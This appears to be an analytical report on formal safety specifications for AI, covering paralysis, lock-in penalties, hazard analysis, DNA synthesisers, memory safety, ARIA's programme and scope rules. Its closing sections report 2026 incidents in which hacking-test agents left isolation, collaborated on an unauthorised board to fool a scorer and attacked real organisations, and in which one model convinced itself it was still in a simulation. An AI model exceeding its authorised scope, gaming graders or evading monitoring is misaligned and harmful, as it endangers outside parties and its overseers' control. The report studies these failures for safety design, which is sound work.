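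The critic who pressed davidad in 2024 about mental influence expects such a list to permit almost nothing. The critic could believe that reducing some simple quantity far enough guarantees safety, but would expect the resulting system to do nothing useful. In davidad's plan, the system may have to be safe under a range of candidate specifications because nobody knows which one is right. The critic thinks such a system would either do nothing or keep the world locked into some least harmful path.

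A list of safety specifications could forbid most useful plans even if each specification permits most of them. Suppose a plan must satisfy all of twenty candidate specifications, and each permits 80 per cent of useful plans. If they forbid plans independently of one another, only about one useful plan in 87 passes. If all twenty forbid the same plans, 80 per cent still pass. The result depends on how much the sets of forbidden plans overlap, and nobody has measured this for real specifications.

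Uncertainty in the world model adds to the problem. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends models that are "sound" without being complete, meaning that everything they imply is true but they leave many things open. Suppose a vessel will reach 46 degrees and the safety limit is 60. If a sound model implies that the temperature will stay below 50, the verifier can approve the plan, but if it implies only that the temperature will stay below 70, the verifier has to block the plan even though the vessel would stay within the limit. Longer-range predictions are usually vaguer. If the range of possible temperatures grew by 10 per cent a day, it would be about seventeen times as wide after a month.

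A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and adds that monitoring a system after deployment would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. The complaint about monitoring is unfair, because the monitor checks the assumptions the guarantee depends on. The complaint about feasibility is hard to dismiss. One of the post's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulator represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but it lacked the certified limit on its error that a verifier would need.

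The same post describes a design that avoids long predictions. An advanced controller does the work while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to prove that after the next couple of steps the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller will be safe for the whole job. A drone could fly in ways nobody can predict ten minutes ahead, as long as it could always land. This permits much more work than requiring a proof about the entire flight. The design suits machines that have a safe state to return to, but no controller can bring back an engineered virus once it has escaped. For a laboratory, the verifier would have to show at every step that nothing has escaped.

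davidad agrees with the critic that paralysis is the most likely way for his approach to fail. He calls the approach a "de-pessimizing" agenda, which suggests that he would start with a system too cautious to act and look for safe ways to make it less so. If the work fell short, people would have a machine that refuses to do things.

That failure is much better than a catastrophe, and in some jobs it hardly matters. A hesitant system could still spend years designing better batteries, and nobody has to put it in charge of a burning aircraft. But a company whose verified system refuses most of its work has a reason to use an unverified one. The sufficiency hypothesis also includes the claim that available technology can satisfy the features, and davidad wanted a system that satisfied them while ending the acute risk period. If every such system took no action, people would be no closer to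 ending that period.

### Lock-in

The critic's other worry was a system that acts, but only to lock the world into one narrow course that it can prove safe. davidad considers this possible if the specification framework handles causality or decision theory differently than he hopes. He gives one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable risk threshold. Many different futures would meet that threshold, and lock-in would eliminate nearly all of them for no extra benefit. He proposes penalising this unnecessary narrowing.

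Suppose that without the system there are four possible futures: A with probability 40 per cent, B with 30, C with 20 and a catastrophe with 10. If we set the catastrophe aside and rescale, A has about 44 per cent, B 33 and C 22. Call these probabilities q, and let p be the probabilities that result from the system's policy. A standard measure of how far p departs from q is

D = Σ p log₂(p / q).

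A policy that prevents the catastrophe and changes nothing else has p = q, so its penalty is zero. A policy that makes A certain also prevents the catastrophe, but its penalty is log₂(1/0.444), or about 1.17 bits. The system would therefore choose the first policy, which leaves A, B and C possible.

This is an improvement on penalising all divergence from the do-nothing baseline, because the system can now prevent the catastrophe without being penalised. The critic replies that the penalty discourages good outcomes as well as bad ones. It usefully deters the system from bringing about A if A is a police state, but the penalty is still 1.17 bits if A is a future in which nobody goes hungry, and the system then has an equally strong reason to leave some people hungry. Many outcomes that people want to be highly likely appear in no specification. Adding the absence of hunger to the goal would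 make the filter remove B and C as well, but the drafters would have to think of adding it.

The critic also doubts that a risk threshold would produce good outcomes. A system could keep the listed catastrophes rarer than one per millennium in a vast number of ways, and most of them might be highly undesirable. The penalty answers this objection fairly well, because it favours outcomes close to what would have happened anyway without the catastrophes. But calculating it requires the probabilities q, and davidad's agnostic world model would give only a range for each of them. A policy might have a small penalty at one end of the range and a large one at the other.

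As a fail-safe, davidad would also limit the system's objective in time. A system that gets credit only for the electricity its panels generate this year gains nothing by securing its position for the next century. The critic asks whether this would also remove any guarantee about what happens after the year ends. It would if a single function expressed both the task and the limits. Drafters could separate them, giving the system credit for one year of work while the verifier checks the effects over fifty. But then the verifier would need the long-range predictions that make cautious systems refuse to act. If the verifier checked only a short period, the system would have no motive to cause or prevent damage in the second year.

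### Robots on roofs

davidad's most concrete reply to the charge of paralysis is the fleet of scripted robots that installs solar panels. He thinks drafters could probably specify this task, and other ambitious and valuable ones, without paralysing the system.

He is probably right about the robots. Engineers know how much weight a roof can bear and how a panel behaves in the wind. The script removes most of the need to predict how people will react to what a robot tells them. A robot that stops halfway through the job does little harm, so the verifier can default to inaction.

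Even so, the drafters would need to make exceptions. Taken literally, the rule against hurting animals would keep a robot off any lawn with ants in it. The rule against irreversible changes to buildings would forbid drilling into a rafter, so the drafters would have to permit holes that a roofer could later fill. The robots could not start work without such exceptions, but writing them requires knowledge of roofs, so a list that permits this much work is already partly specific to one deployment.

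The robots are evidence that a cautious specification can still permit valuable work, but not that such a specification would let a system end the acute risk period, which may require changing the world quickly and on a very large scale.

Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks for which people can formally verify that an answer is sound and unique. The closest anyone has come to answering is probably davidad, who guessed in 2026 that problems with a unique answer account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. If he is right, even the lower figure would be worth trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but at least 88 per cent of the economy would be left to people and to systems without such proofs. davidad was also assuming a separate specification for each problem, so a generic list on its own might permit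 much less.

The 2024 critic suspected that finding an adequate safety specification would be hardly easier than specifying everything people value. This looks wrong for installing solar panels, since protecting a roof doesn't require a full account of human values, but it may well be right for a general adviser, whose job is to change what people believe and decide.

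## Properties written for each deployment

Drafters could probably write safety properties for the solar robots because engineers already understand roofs. That suggests writing properties for each deployment instead of a single list for all systems. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves write that the right specification depends on the application and its context, citing the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf.

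When an AI system has a narrow job, they say, drafters can often define safety in terms of that job. A car needs rules about lawful driving and collisions, a program needs to do its work without security holes, and a system that searches for new medicines needs a limit on how harmful its molecules may be. A general assistant may need a broad definition of harm, which is much harder to write. davidad is one of the paper's two lead authors, so he evidently sees no conflict between this view and his sufficiency hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns only existential outcomes, while safety rules for a car must also cover ordinary collisions.

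Writing properties for a single deployment also lets drafters skip some definitions. They can't specify a correct pedestrian detector, because nobody can state mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. But they can require the car as a whole to stay at least a metre and a half from every person in the world model, however the detector works.

But choosing a domain doesn't produce a specification by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, and some of their specifications leave much more open than others.

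| Application | What the specification asks for | What drafters must still define |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | The new program behaves like the old one and has none of the listed kinds of security hole | Little beyond the list of security holes |
| Household robot | It does the chores and no harm comes to people | Harm |
| Medical diagnosis | It diagnoses precisely and recommends effective treatment | When a diagnosis is right and a treatment effective |
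| Stabilising the climate | The climate stays stable and the ecosystem healthy | Stability and health |

The robot's specification still depends on the word "harm", even though it covers only a house and not the whole world. Drafters need some method for deriving safety properties from a domain.

### From hazards to requirements

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts such a method from safety engineering. The method begins with the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets in snow.

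Within that domain, the assessors look for hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. Khlaaf gives them five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where trouble could start, characteristics the law often protects, such as age or race, and assets such as data or money. The assessors have to consider how the categories interact, even where they see no risk at first. They then rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood and propose measures to reduce it, which become the system's safety requirements. The assessors rate the hazards again with the measures in place and repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

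Khlaaf stresses that a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers wanted. A delivery robot that takes the fastest route may be working as intended when it knocks somebody over. Khlaaf therefore separates safety from value alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right goals, and a system with a well-intentioned goal still needs a hazard analysis.

Khlaaf's severity scale does not separate the end of civilisation from an ordinary fatal accident. The highest of its four categories already includes a single death, so a crash that kills one passenger and a pandemic that kills a billion people would get the same severity rating. Assessors who thought the crash more likely would give it priority. Drafters could easily add higher categories, but they would also need to estimate the likelihood of events that have never happened. Khlaaf calls estimating the probability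 of AI failures an open problem even for ordinary hazards.

### A missed skin cancer

One of Khlaaf's examples is a neural network that classifies growths in pictures of skin as cancerous or benign. The hazard is that the training data doesn't properly represent some groups of patients. It becomes dangerous when somebody uses the network on a patient whose skin isn't white, because the network may classify a cancer as benign. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, which means critical and probable. Since a missed skin cancer can kill, an assessor could argue for the highest severity.

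Khlaaf's entry leaves the remedy blank and doesn't turn the hazard into a formal property, but drafters could write one. They might first try limiting the network's overall miss rate to 6 per cent. These invented figures show why that limit would fail.

| Patients | Cancers | Cancers missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 9,500 | 380 | 4% |
| Darker skin | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 530 | 5.3% |

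The network meets the overall limit even though it misses nearly a third of the cancers in darker skin. The hazard entry points to a better property, which sets the limit for every group g in the stated domain:

P(network answers "benign" | patient has cancer and belongs to g) ≤ 0.06.

A network that called every growth cancerous would satisfy this, so the drafters would also need to limit false alarms to keep it useful. For groups that the tests didn't cover, they could add

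g is outside the tested domain ⇒ the system refers the patient to a doctor.

A verifier could prove the referral rule by examining the ordinary software around the network, if that software has a record of each patient's group. The miss rate is harder to prove. If the network were tested on 49 cancers in darker skin and missed none, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate on such cancers was below 6 per cent. That is useful evidence but not proof, and it depends on future patients resembling the ones in the test. Khlaaf points out that a designer determines how a network learns but not what it learns, and that most techniques for proving things about software don't yet work on neural networks.

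None of the generic properties would have led anyone to this limit. The network only displays a word, so it crosses no boundary and uses hardly any energy. The harm from missing a cancer may be irreversible, but a world model that leaves out skin tone wouldn't predict the miss. The example is weaker evidence that hazard analysis prevents catastrophes, because doctors already knew about skin cancer and about unrepresentative data.

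Some critics would keep the hazard analysis and drop the formal property. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on AI safety, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library says that even with a proof relative to a world model, somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen. His objection is reasonable for the network's miss rate, because most of the assurance there comes from noticing the hazard and testing for it. But a proof shows that the software has no path around the referral rule, which is hard to establish by discussion or a few thousand tests.

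### Machines that make DNA

The dispute over DNA synthesisers concerns a hazard that could kill millions. A synthesiser builds a strand of DNA from a sequence the user enters. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have proposed synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues list these among the easier early projects, along with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

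The same paper also outlines a much more ambitious version. An AI system would reject any sequence that somebody could use to produce a pathogen, toxic chemical or other harmful substance, and accept sequences likely to benefit people. The system would verify that the risk from each accepted sequence stayed below a cautious limit.

Let L be a written list of forbidden sequences and H the set of all harmful ones. The modest proposal requires

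the machine makes x ⇒ x is not in L,

and the ambitious one requires

the machine makes x ⇒ x is not in H.

A computer can check whether x is in L, but nobody knows how to compute H. The same DNA sequence might do nothing in a test tube and a great deal in a human cell, and a new virus may harm people in ways that depend on the whole body. In 2022, researchers simulated twenty minutes in the life of a very simple cell made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated, and some infections take years to do their damage. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker says that verifying DNA as safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

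He attributes that requirement to Tegmark and Omohundro, but it fits the ambitious version much better than a machine that can't make certain pathogens, because checking sequences against a list doesn't require a simulated body. However, a harmful sequence may differ slightly from everything on the list. A genome of 10,000 letters has more than 10³⁸ variants that differ in exactly ten places. Most of those may be harmless, but nobody could examine them one by one. The drafters would have to forbid sequences similar to a listed pathogen and decide how similar is too similar. Even then, the rule would miss a pathogen that resembled nothing on the list.

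Defenders of provably safe synthesisers accept that nobody can tell in general which sequences are harmful. They conclude that permission should then be very conservative. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already need committees to approve some of their work, and a machine could similarly refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had judged it safe. The property becomes

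the machine makes x ⇒ an authorised body has signed x.

This property is conservative in the strict sense, since it blocks even a harmless sequence until somebody approves it. It also answers the objection about biology, because verification doesn't require knowing what any sequence does. The proof only has to show that the machine checks signatures correctly and that nobody can bypass the check. Tegmark and Omohundro's wider proposal includes sensors that erase a device's secret keys when somebody tampers with it.

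Critics reply that a proof applies to a design, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they receive matches it. A manufacturer might have added a hidden way to bypass the check. Finding it could require taking the machine apart, so relying on the proof would also require regular inspections. These would be a serious practical burden, but people already accept similar inspections for nuclear material and passenger aircraft.

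The amount of blocked work may matter more. If laboratories want a million new sequences a year and the committee can examine 20,000, 98 per cent of the requests will wait. The authority could use software to approve the obvious cases, but that software would have to judge which sequences are harmless, which is a milder form of the problem of computing H. It is milder because the software could send every doubtful case to the committee, so most of its mistakes would cause delay instead of harm.

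The signature rule is much more plausible than the ambitious version, but it doesn't solve the problem the ambitious version was meant to solve. If the committee signs a dangerous sequence, the machine makes it and every proof remains valid. The rule would also work unchanged for a drone that needs a signed flight plan, because all the knowledge of biology is in the committee's decisions.

### Memory errors and everything else

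Software offers a better test of generic properties, because programmers have used one, memory safety, on a very large scale. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes computer memory that it shouldn't. This rule is the same for software in a game, a bank or a pacemaker. If somebody enters a name of 500 letters where an unsafe program has set aside room for 16, the program may write the extra letters over neighbouring data. An attacker who chooses those letters carefully may be able to take control of the computer.

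Some programming languages enforce memory safety. In Rust, the compiler's borrow checker rejects programs that might break the memory rules, except in sections the programmer has marked as unsafe. Microsoft has attributed about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixes each year to memory errors, and Google has given a similar figure for serious bugs in its Chrome browser. In Android, Google's phone operating system, the share fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024 as programmers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. Google reported a share below 20 per cent for 2025.

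A memory-safe program can still fail to do its job. A payroll program could pay everybody's salary into one person's account without a single memory error. To rule that out, drafters have to specify functional correctness, meaning that the program produces the right results, which differ from one program to the next. A program that sorts a list only has to output exactly the items in the input, in order. To specify the right results for payroll, the drafters would need the employment contracts and the tax code.

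The success of memory safety offers some support for a generic list, but that success depends on two unusual advantages. A verifier can check memory safety by examining the program alone, without a model of the outside world. Programmers also almost never need a memory error, so forbidding them rules out very little useful work. Boundary preservation has neither advantage, because checking it requires a model of people's bodies and enforcing it would block surgery.

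Even with these advantages, the coverage is only partial. If memory errors cause 70 of every 100 vulnerabilities and a programming language eliminates them all, 30 remain, and an attacker may need only one. A list of generic properties that excluded 70 per cent of catastrophes would reduce a risk of one in 1,000 to three in 10,000. That would be a major achievement, but the list would still not be sufficient.

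Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* gives reasons to doubt that a specification of functional correctness can be written for most systems. Galois is a contract research company. In his talk *Proofs in the Wild*, Dodds (2024) lists parsers, cryptography, protocols and cyber-physical systems among the things he has written proofs about since joining the company. Because Galois earns money from formal proofs, its doubts about where they apply deserve some weight.

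The essay distinguishes difficult projects from merely expensive ones. Compilers translate code into machine instructions, and researchers have already built a formally verified one. Verifying another, larger compiler would be very expensive, but people know how to do it. Verifying a web browser is difficult because nobody has an agreed mathematical statement of what a browser is supposed to do. According to Galois, good specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe a clear boundary between a system and its surroundings, the people involved agree on them, and they don't change much when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of some operating systems meet these conditions, and formal verification has had its successes in these areas.

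Even PDF, the common document format, has been hard to specify. Galois worked on a formal specification for several years with the organisation that maintains the standard. The specification neither described how real PDF readers behave nor settled how they ought to behave. Many documents break the standard slightly, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way because users blame the reader when a file won't open. In a large collection, Galois could identify some files as good and some as malicious, but most fell in between.

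Customers weren't much help either. One might provide two slides as the specification of a huge system, and another a 7,000-page document. When Galois found that a system contradicted its documents, the customer might say that the difference didn't matter, or that somebody had changed the system six months earlier. When Galois asked whether a specification should allow some unusual behaviour, customers often hadn't thought about it.

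This objection is strong against specifying everything a system should do, but weaker against a safety specification, which can leave most behaviour open. For example, drafters can require that a browser never send a saved password to the wrong website without having a complete account of browsers. Galois itself says that most systems obey some formal specification in their core functions, but that the specification becomes unclear outside them. Drafters may therefore be able to write several useful properties for a power station without specifying the whole station, but they can't easily show that those properties exclude every catastrophe the station could cause.

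Galois expects this to matter more as AI makes proofs easier to produce. People would quickly verify compilers and operating-system cores, then get stuck, because even an AI that can prove anything can't decide what its users want.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest practical commitment to the ideas in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that has come up so far, and its plans have changed considerably. davidad's original 2024 thesis for the programme described a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world effects of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed specifications for a given application. He wanted to demonstrate this convincingly in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or planning clinical trials.

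davidad didn't propose one list of properties for all these applications, or even one list of the kinds of things in the world. He thought such a list would be endless. Instead, researchers would build a common mathematical language in which experts on grids or epidemics could write their own models and specifications and connect them. A model of an epidemic could then feed into a model of a grid, since a lockdown changes when people use electricity. The generic part of the programme was the language, and the experts would supply the properties.

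He also hoped that good demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to use frontier AI only behind such gatekeepers. To agree to this, they would have to believe that the research would take less than fifteen years and that the safe applications along the way would capture more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

General-purpose AI improved faster than davidad had expected, so he cancelled the selection of a team that would have trained specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, he said he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the team's work. The programme would instead expand its mathematical toolkit from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall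 for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI is making skilled attackers more common.

In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann completed the change by moving £18 million from training specialised AI to the toolkit and making cybersecurity the first application. She cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a helicopter with people in it. Later work may extend to energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices. An appendix lists 39 possible domains, from compilers to vaccine supply chains. Ammann also funds tools that help people work out what to specify when each of them knows only part of the answer, so she isn't assuming that the specifications already exist.

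This history is weak evidence against generic properties. The programme has funded particular applications and tools for writing specifications, even though its founding director had conjectured that a modest set of properties could prevent existential catastrophe. But a demonstration for a grid operator needs a specification for a grid whether or not the conjecture is true. davidad and Ammann attribute the pivot to the speed of AI progress, the threat of cyberattacks and the fading prospect of an international agreement, and neither says that anyone tried a generic list and found gaps in it.

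Success in cybersecurity wouldn't prove the case for deployment-specific properties either. Several of Ammann's first examples, including cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating-system cores, are systems that Galois considers easy to specify. A verified firewall would show that AI can reduce the work needed for such proofs. It would be much weaker evidence that anyone can specify a safe response to an epidemic, where the system has to affect millions of people who disagree about what they want.

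### The edges of a domain

Hazard analysis protects people only from hazards that somebody thinks of. Khlaaf's categories help assessors look in places they might otherwise ignore, but they produce more combinations than a team can study carefully. For a single application, her main headings give eight kinds of people, six places where trouble could start, nineteen protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, or 6,384 combinations. Even a team that studied them all could still miss a hazard that fits none of them. For example, no heading covers the other AI systems in the same market, so an assessor who worked through every combination for one irrigation pump might never ask what happens when ten thousand farmers install the same pump.

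Khlaaf recommends other techniques for finding failures that emerge from interactions, and invites assessors to add their own categories. That would help within one deployment, but less when the catastrophe arises across deployments, as in gradual disempowerment, because each team is responsible only for its own domain. The hospital's assessors would study the scheduling system and the bank's would study the loan system, but nobody would be responsible for checking whether people could still run the country.

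Engineers learned much of what they know about aircraft hazards by investigating crashes. They can't learn about human extinction this way, so a list of properties for a dangerous AI system would rely far more on imagination.

Even a complete list protects people only while the system stays in its domain. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that when a self-driving car leaves its domain, a backup system should take over with a smaller set of core rules. This should work well for snow, which sensors can detect, but it works badly when the domain depends on why somebody is using the system. For example, a tool for designing proteins might have a specification written for vaccine research. A terrorist's request could look exactly like a vaccine researcher's, so no sensor would detect that the tool had left its domain.

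Users can also turn a narrow tool into something much broader. *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives the example of a user who asks an AI tool for the best action, written as commands for a robot. If the user adds a few lines of code to run the commands and ask again, the tool becomes an agent. The original specification may have covered only the quality of the tool's advice.

This approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, which have no particular domain. Khlaaf says this has made evaluating their safety intractable, because they have too many applications and therefore too many risks. She proposes assessing each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. She thinks insisting on solving the general case first would be unproductive.

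This is sensible advice for a company that sells an AI system to hospitals. But the developer of a chatbot that anyone can ask anything would have to either assess thousands of uses or make the chatbot refuse any use nobody had assessed. If each assessment took five people three months, assessing 10,000 uses would take 12,500 person-years. AI could do much of that work, but users would keep inventing new uses, and a chatbot that refused all of them would no longer be general-purpose.

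Dalrymple and colleagues consider what a specification for such a chatbot might include. A rule against giving harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, since whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything. A rule against giving advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

Deployment-specific properties are therefore weakest for the systems that can do the most. An irrigation pump has a clear domain, and the worst it can do is drain an aquifer. A general-purpose agent that writes software, runs laboratories and advises governments could cause nearly any catastrophe, and it has no single job from which the people writing its properties could derive a list of hazards.

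## Generic rules with deployment-specific content

Even an agent without a fixed job works on one assignment at a time, and a rule can refer to whatever that assignment is. For example, "Do not affect systems outside your authorised scope" can have the same wording for an agent that repairs a hospital's software and for one that books flights, although the systems in scope are different. Such a rule falls between a generic property and a deployment-specific one, because people fill in its content for each use.

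Some rules that drafters might use for other reasons already work this way. "Never use more than your permits allow" needs a permitted amount for each aquifer, and a DNA synthesiser that makes only signed sequences needs a committee that knows biology to decide which ones to sign.

### One rule, two deployments

Let A be the set of things the system is authorised to affect, and let Δₓ be its effect on a thing x over a period T, compared with doing nothing. The scope rule is then

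P(Δₓ > τ for some x that is not in A) ≤ ε,

where τ is the largest effect that people will tolerate and ε is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The table fills in the rule with invented values for a robot that installs solar panels and an AI agent taking a test of its hacking ability.

| What drafters fill in | Solar robot | Agent in a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| A, what the system may affect | The roof on the work order, the panels and its own tools | Twelve test machines, listed by network address |
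| Δ, how to measure an effect | Cost of damage, with any injury counting as unlimited | Number of messages sent to a machine |
| τ, the tolerated effect | £5, about the price of a trampled plant | 0 |
| T, the period | 25 years, the life of the panels | The test and the following 30 days |
| ε, the permitted chance of a violation | 1 in 100,000 per roof | 1 in 1,000,000 per test |

Engineers could write one program that reads the list A and blocks messages to any machine not on it, and a verifier could prove that the program does this for every possible list. The fixed form saves work because nobody would have to repeat that proof for the next assignment. Ammann hopes for something similar on a much larger scale. She compares the common modelling language her programme is developing to the relational model of 1970, which led to the database language SQL. A bank and a library can both use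 SQL, although their tables hold very different data.

This approach saves the most work for general-purpose agents. Listing the machines an assignment involves might take ten minutes, whereas a full hazard analysis of every possible use could take thousands of person-years.

But the form alone provides no coverage. Let S(A) be the set of trajectories that satisfy the rule when the scope is A. If B contains everything in A and more, then S(A) ⊆ S(B), so widening the scope can weaken the protection but never strengthen it. Every catastrophe satisfies the rule if A contains the whole world, while the system can hardly do anything if A is empty. A company whose robot keeps stopping beside a neighbour's hedge has a reason to add the hedge to A, and later the garden. Drafters can at least forbid the system to edit A, a rule that also needs very little local knowledge.

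The measure of an effect matters as much as the scope. Messages are easy to count because computers can log them, but the count misses any harm that results when a person acts on the agent's report. Somebody also has to choose ε, and the neighbour would probably want a smaller number than the roofer. Ammann wants public debate about such limits, as well as bargaining methods for combining people's preferences when they disagree.

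### Rules for when the assumptions fail

Drafters fill in a rule for the conditions they expect. In their outline of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues use layers to prepare for other conditions.

The top layer is a "rulebook", a set of rules in which some outrank others. For example, avoiding a pedestrian would outrank staying on the right side of a double yellow line. The ranking can leave some pairs of rules unordered. Beneath the rulebook is the backup system's smaller core specification. There can be several layers, each with fewer rules than the one above.

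The backup has its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. If W₁ is the set of conditions that the detailed specification assumes and W₀ is the larger set that the core assumes, the verifier has to prove that

conditions in W₁ ⇒ the rulebook holds,

conditions in W₀ ⇒ the core specification holds.

The second proof has to cover more possible worlds, so drafters can expect it to guarantee less or to make the car more cautious. Suppose a core rule requires the car to be able to stop within the road it can see is clear. Ignoring reaction time, stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the grip of the tyres. A car on dry asphalt can then stop from 50 kilometres an hour in about 14 metres. If the backup assumes only a seventh of that grip, as on ice, the car may do no more than 19 kilometres an hour when it can see the same 14 metres of clear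 road.

Generic properties suit the core layer well, because that layer has to work when the system has little information about where it is. For a software agent, the core rules might be to contact only listed machines, keep the stop command working and wait for a person. Even these rules need some deployment-specific content, since waiting is a poor choice for a system that controls a power grid.

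The handover to the backup depends on monitors that check the rulebook's assumptions, so a monitor will detect ice only if somebody thought to list grip as one of those assumptions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had targeted real organisations or people during tests of hacking ability. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but they provide a rough test of whether generic rules would have covered failures that the testers had not foreseen. The comparison with such rules is this report's own analysis, because the investigators were not evaluating lists of safety properties.

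OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest such incident. In July, agents taking an internal test called ExploitGym left an environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was meant to work alone and obtain a hidden piece of data by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. Two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that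 they could fool it. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records, and they warn that they probably missed some of the AI's errors.

The attack broke the scope rule, and the message board broke a rule that the agents should work in isolation. People could have stated both rules beforehand, and to some extent they had. The instructions permitted agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that an agent would fail if it used any other approach.

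To fill in the scope, drafters would have needed a list of the test's machines and each one's purpose. The agents had permission to use one shared internal service for a single purpose, but they used it for others. A list of permitted systems would have included that service, so checking against it would not have caught the first step. So A has to contain pairs, each with a system and a permitted use.

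Even a better list might not have stopped the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. A few refused. A verifier would not have relied on the agents' obedience. OpenAI's isolated environment didn't rely on it either, but it had flaws that nobody knew about, even though OpenAI had tested it. A proof that the environment had no such flaws would have helped more than a better-worded rule.

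A rule or barrier does little if people don't respond to signs that it is failing. OpenAI says its current monitoring software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not monitoring these tests. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

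Resource limits might also have helped. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an extraordinary amount of reasoning, so a cap on computation could have stopped many of them early, with no need for a rule about Hugging Face or hacking. But the agents pooled their work, and a cap on each agent would have done little to limit what 1,200 of them could do together.

The ranking of rules may have mattered more than their number. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An agent that ranks finishing the task above staying in scope has a reason to leave the scope whenever the task is impossible. A rulebook would rank staying in scope above finishing. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when they find a task impossible. This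 amounts to teaching them to rank scope first, though training can't guarantee that they will.

### A simulation connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs, or about one in 23,500. The six runs involved three versions of Claude.

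The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data. The scope rule would have covered all six runs, and the people running the tests could have stated it in one sentence. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

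The scope would have needed careful wording. In one scenario, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website, and in four runs Claude attacked the real company. A scope that permitted attacks on "the target company" could have covered either one, while a list of network addresses would have permitted attacks only on the machines in the test.

If a verifier had checked Claude's actions against the test's official description, its world model would have contained no internet and no outside organisations, so an attack on a real company would have looked like an attack on a simulated one. The attack could have passed checks for both reversibility and low impact, since a simulated network is easy to reset. The list of addresses does not depend on the description being right, because it blocks every unlisted machine, including those the drafters don't know exist. However, it also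 blocks harmless websites.

A rule against attacking real systems would have been weaker, because an agent can follow it only if it can identify which systems are real. The oldest of the three models recognised that it had probably reached a real company but continued. The second, Mythos 5, reasoned that publishing its malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The software ran on 15 real systems. The third model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

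This case would have been unusually easy for the layered design to handle. A monitor could have tested the assumption of no internet access by trying to load a public web page. If the page loaded, that would have been a reason to stop the test.

### A maintainer under pressure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had opened the connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven AI models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35.

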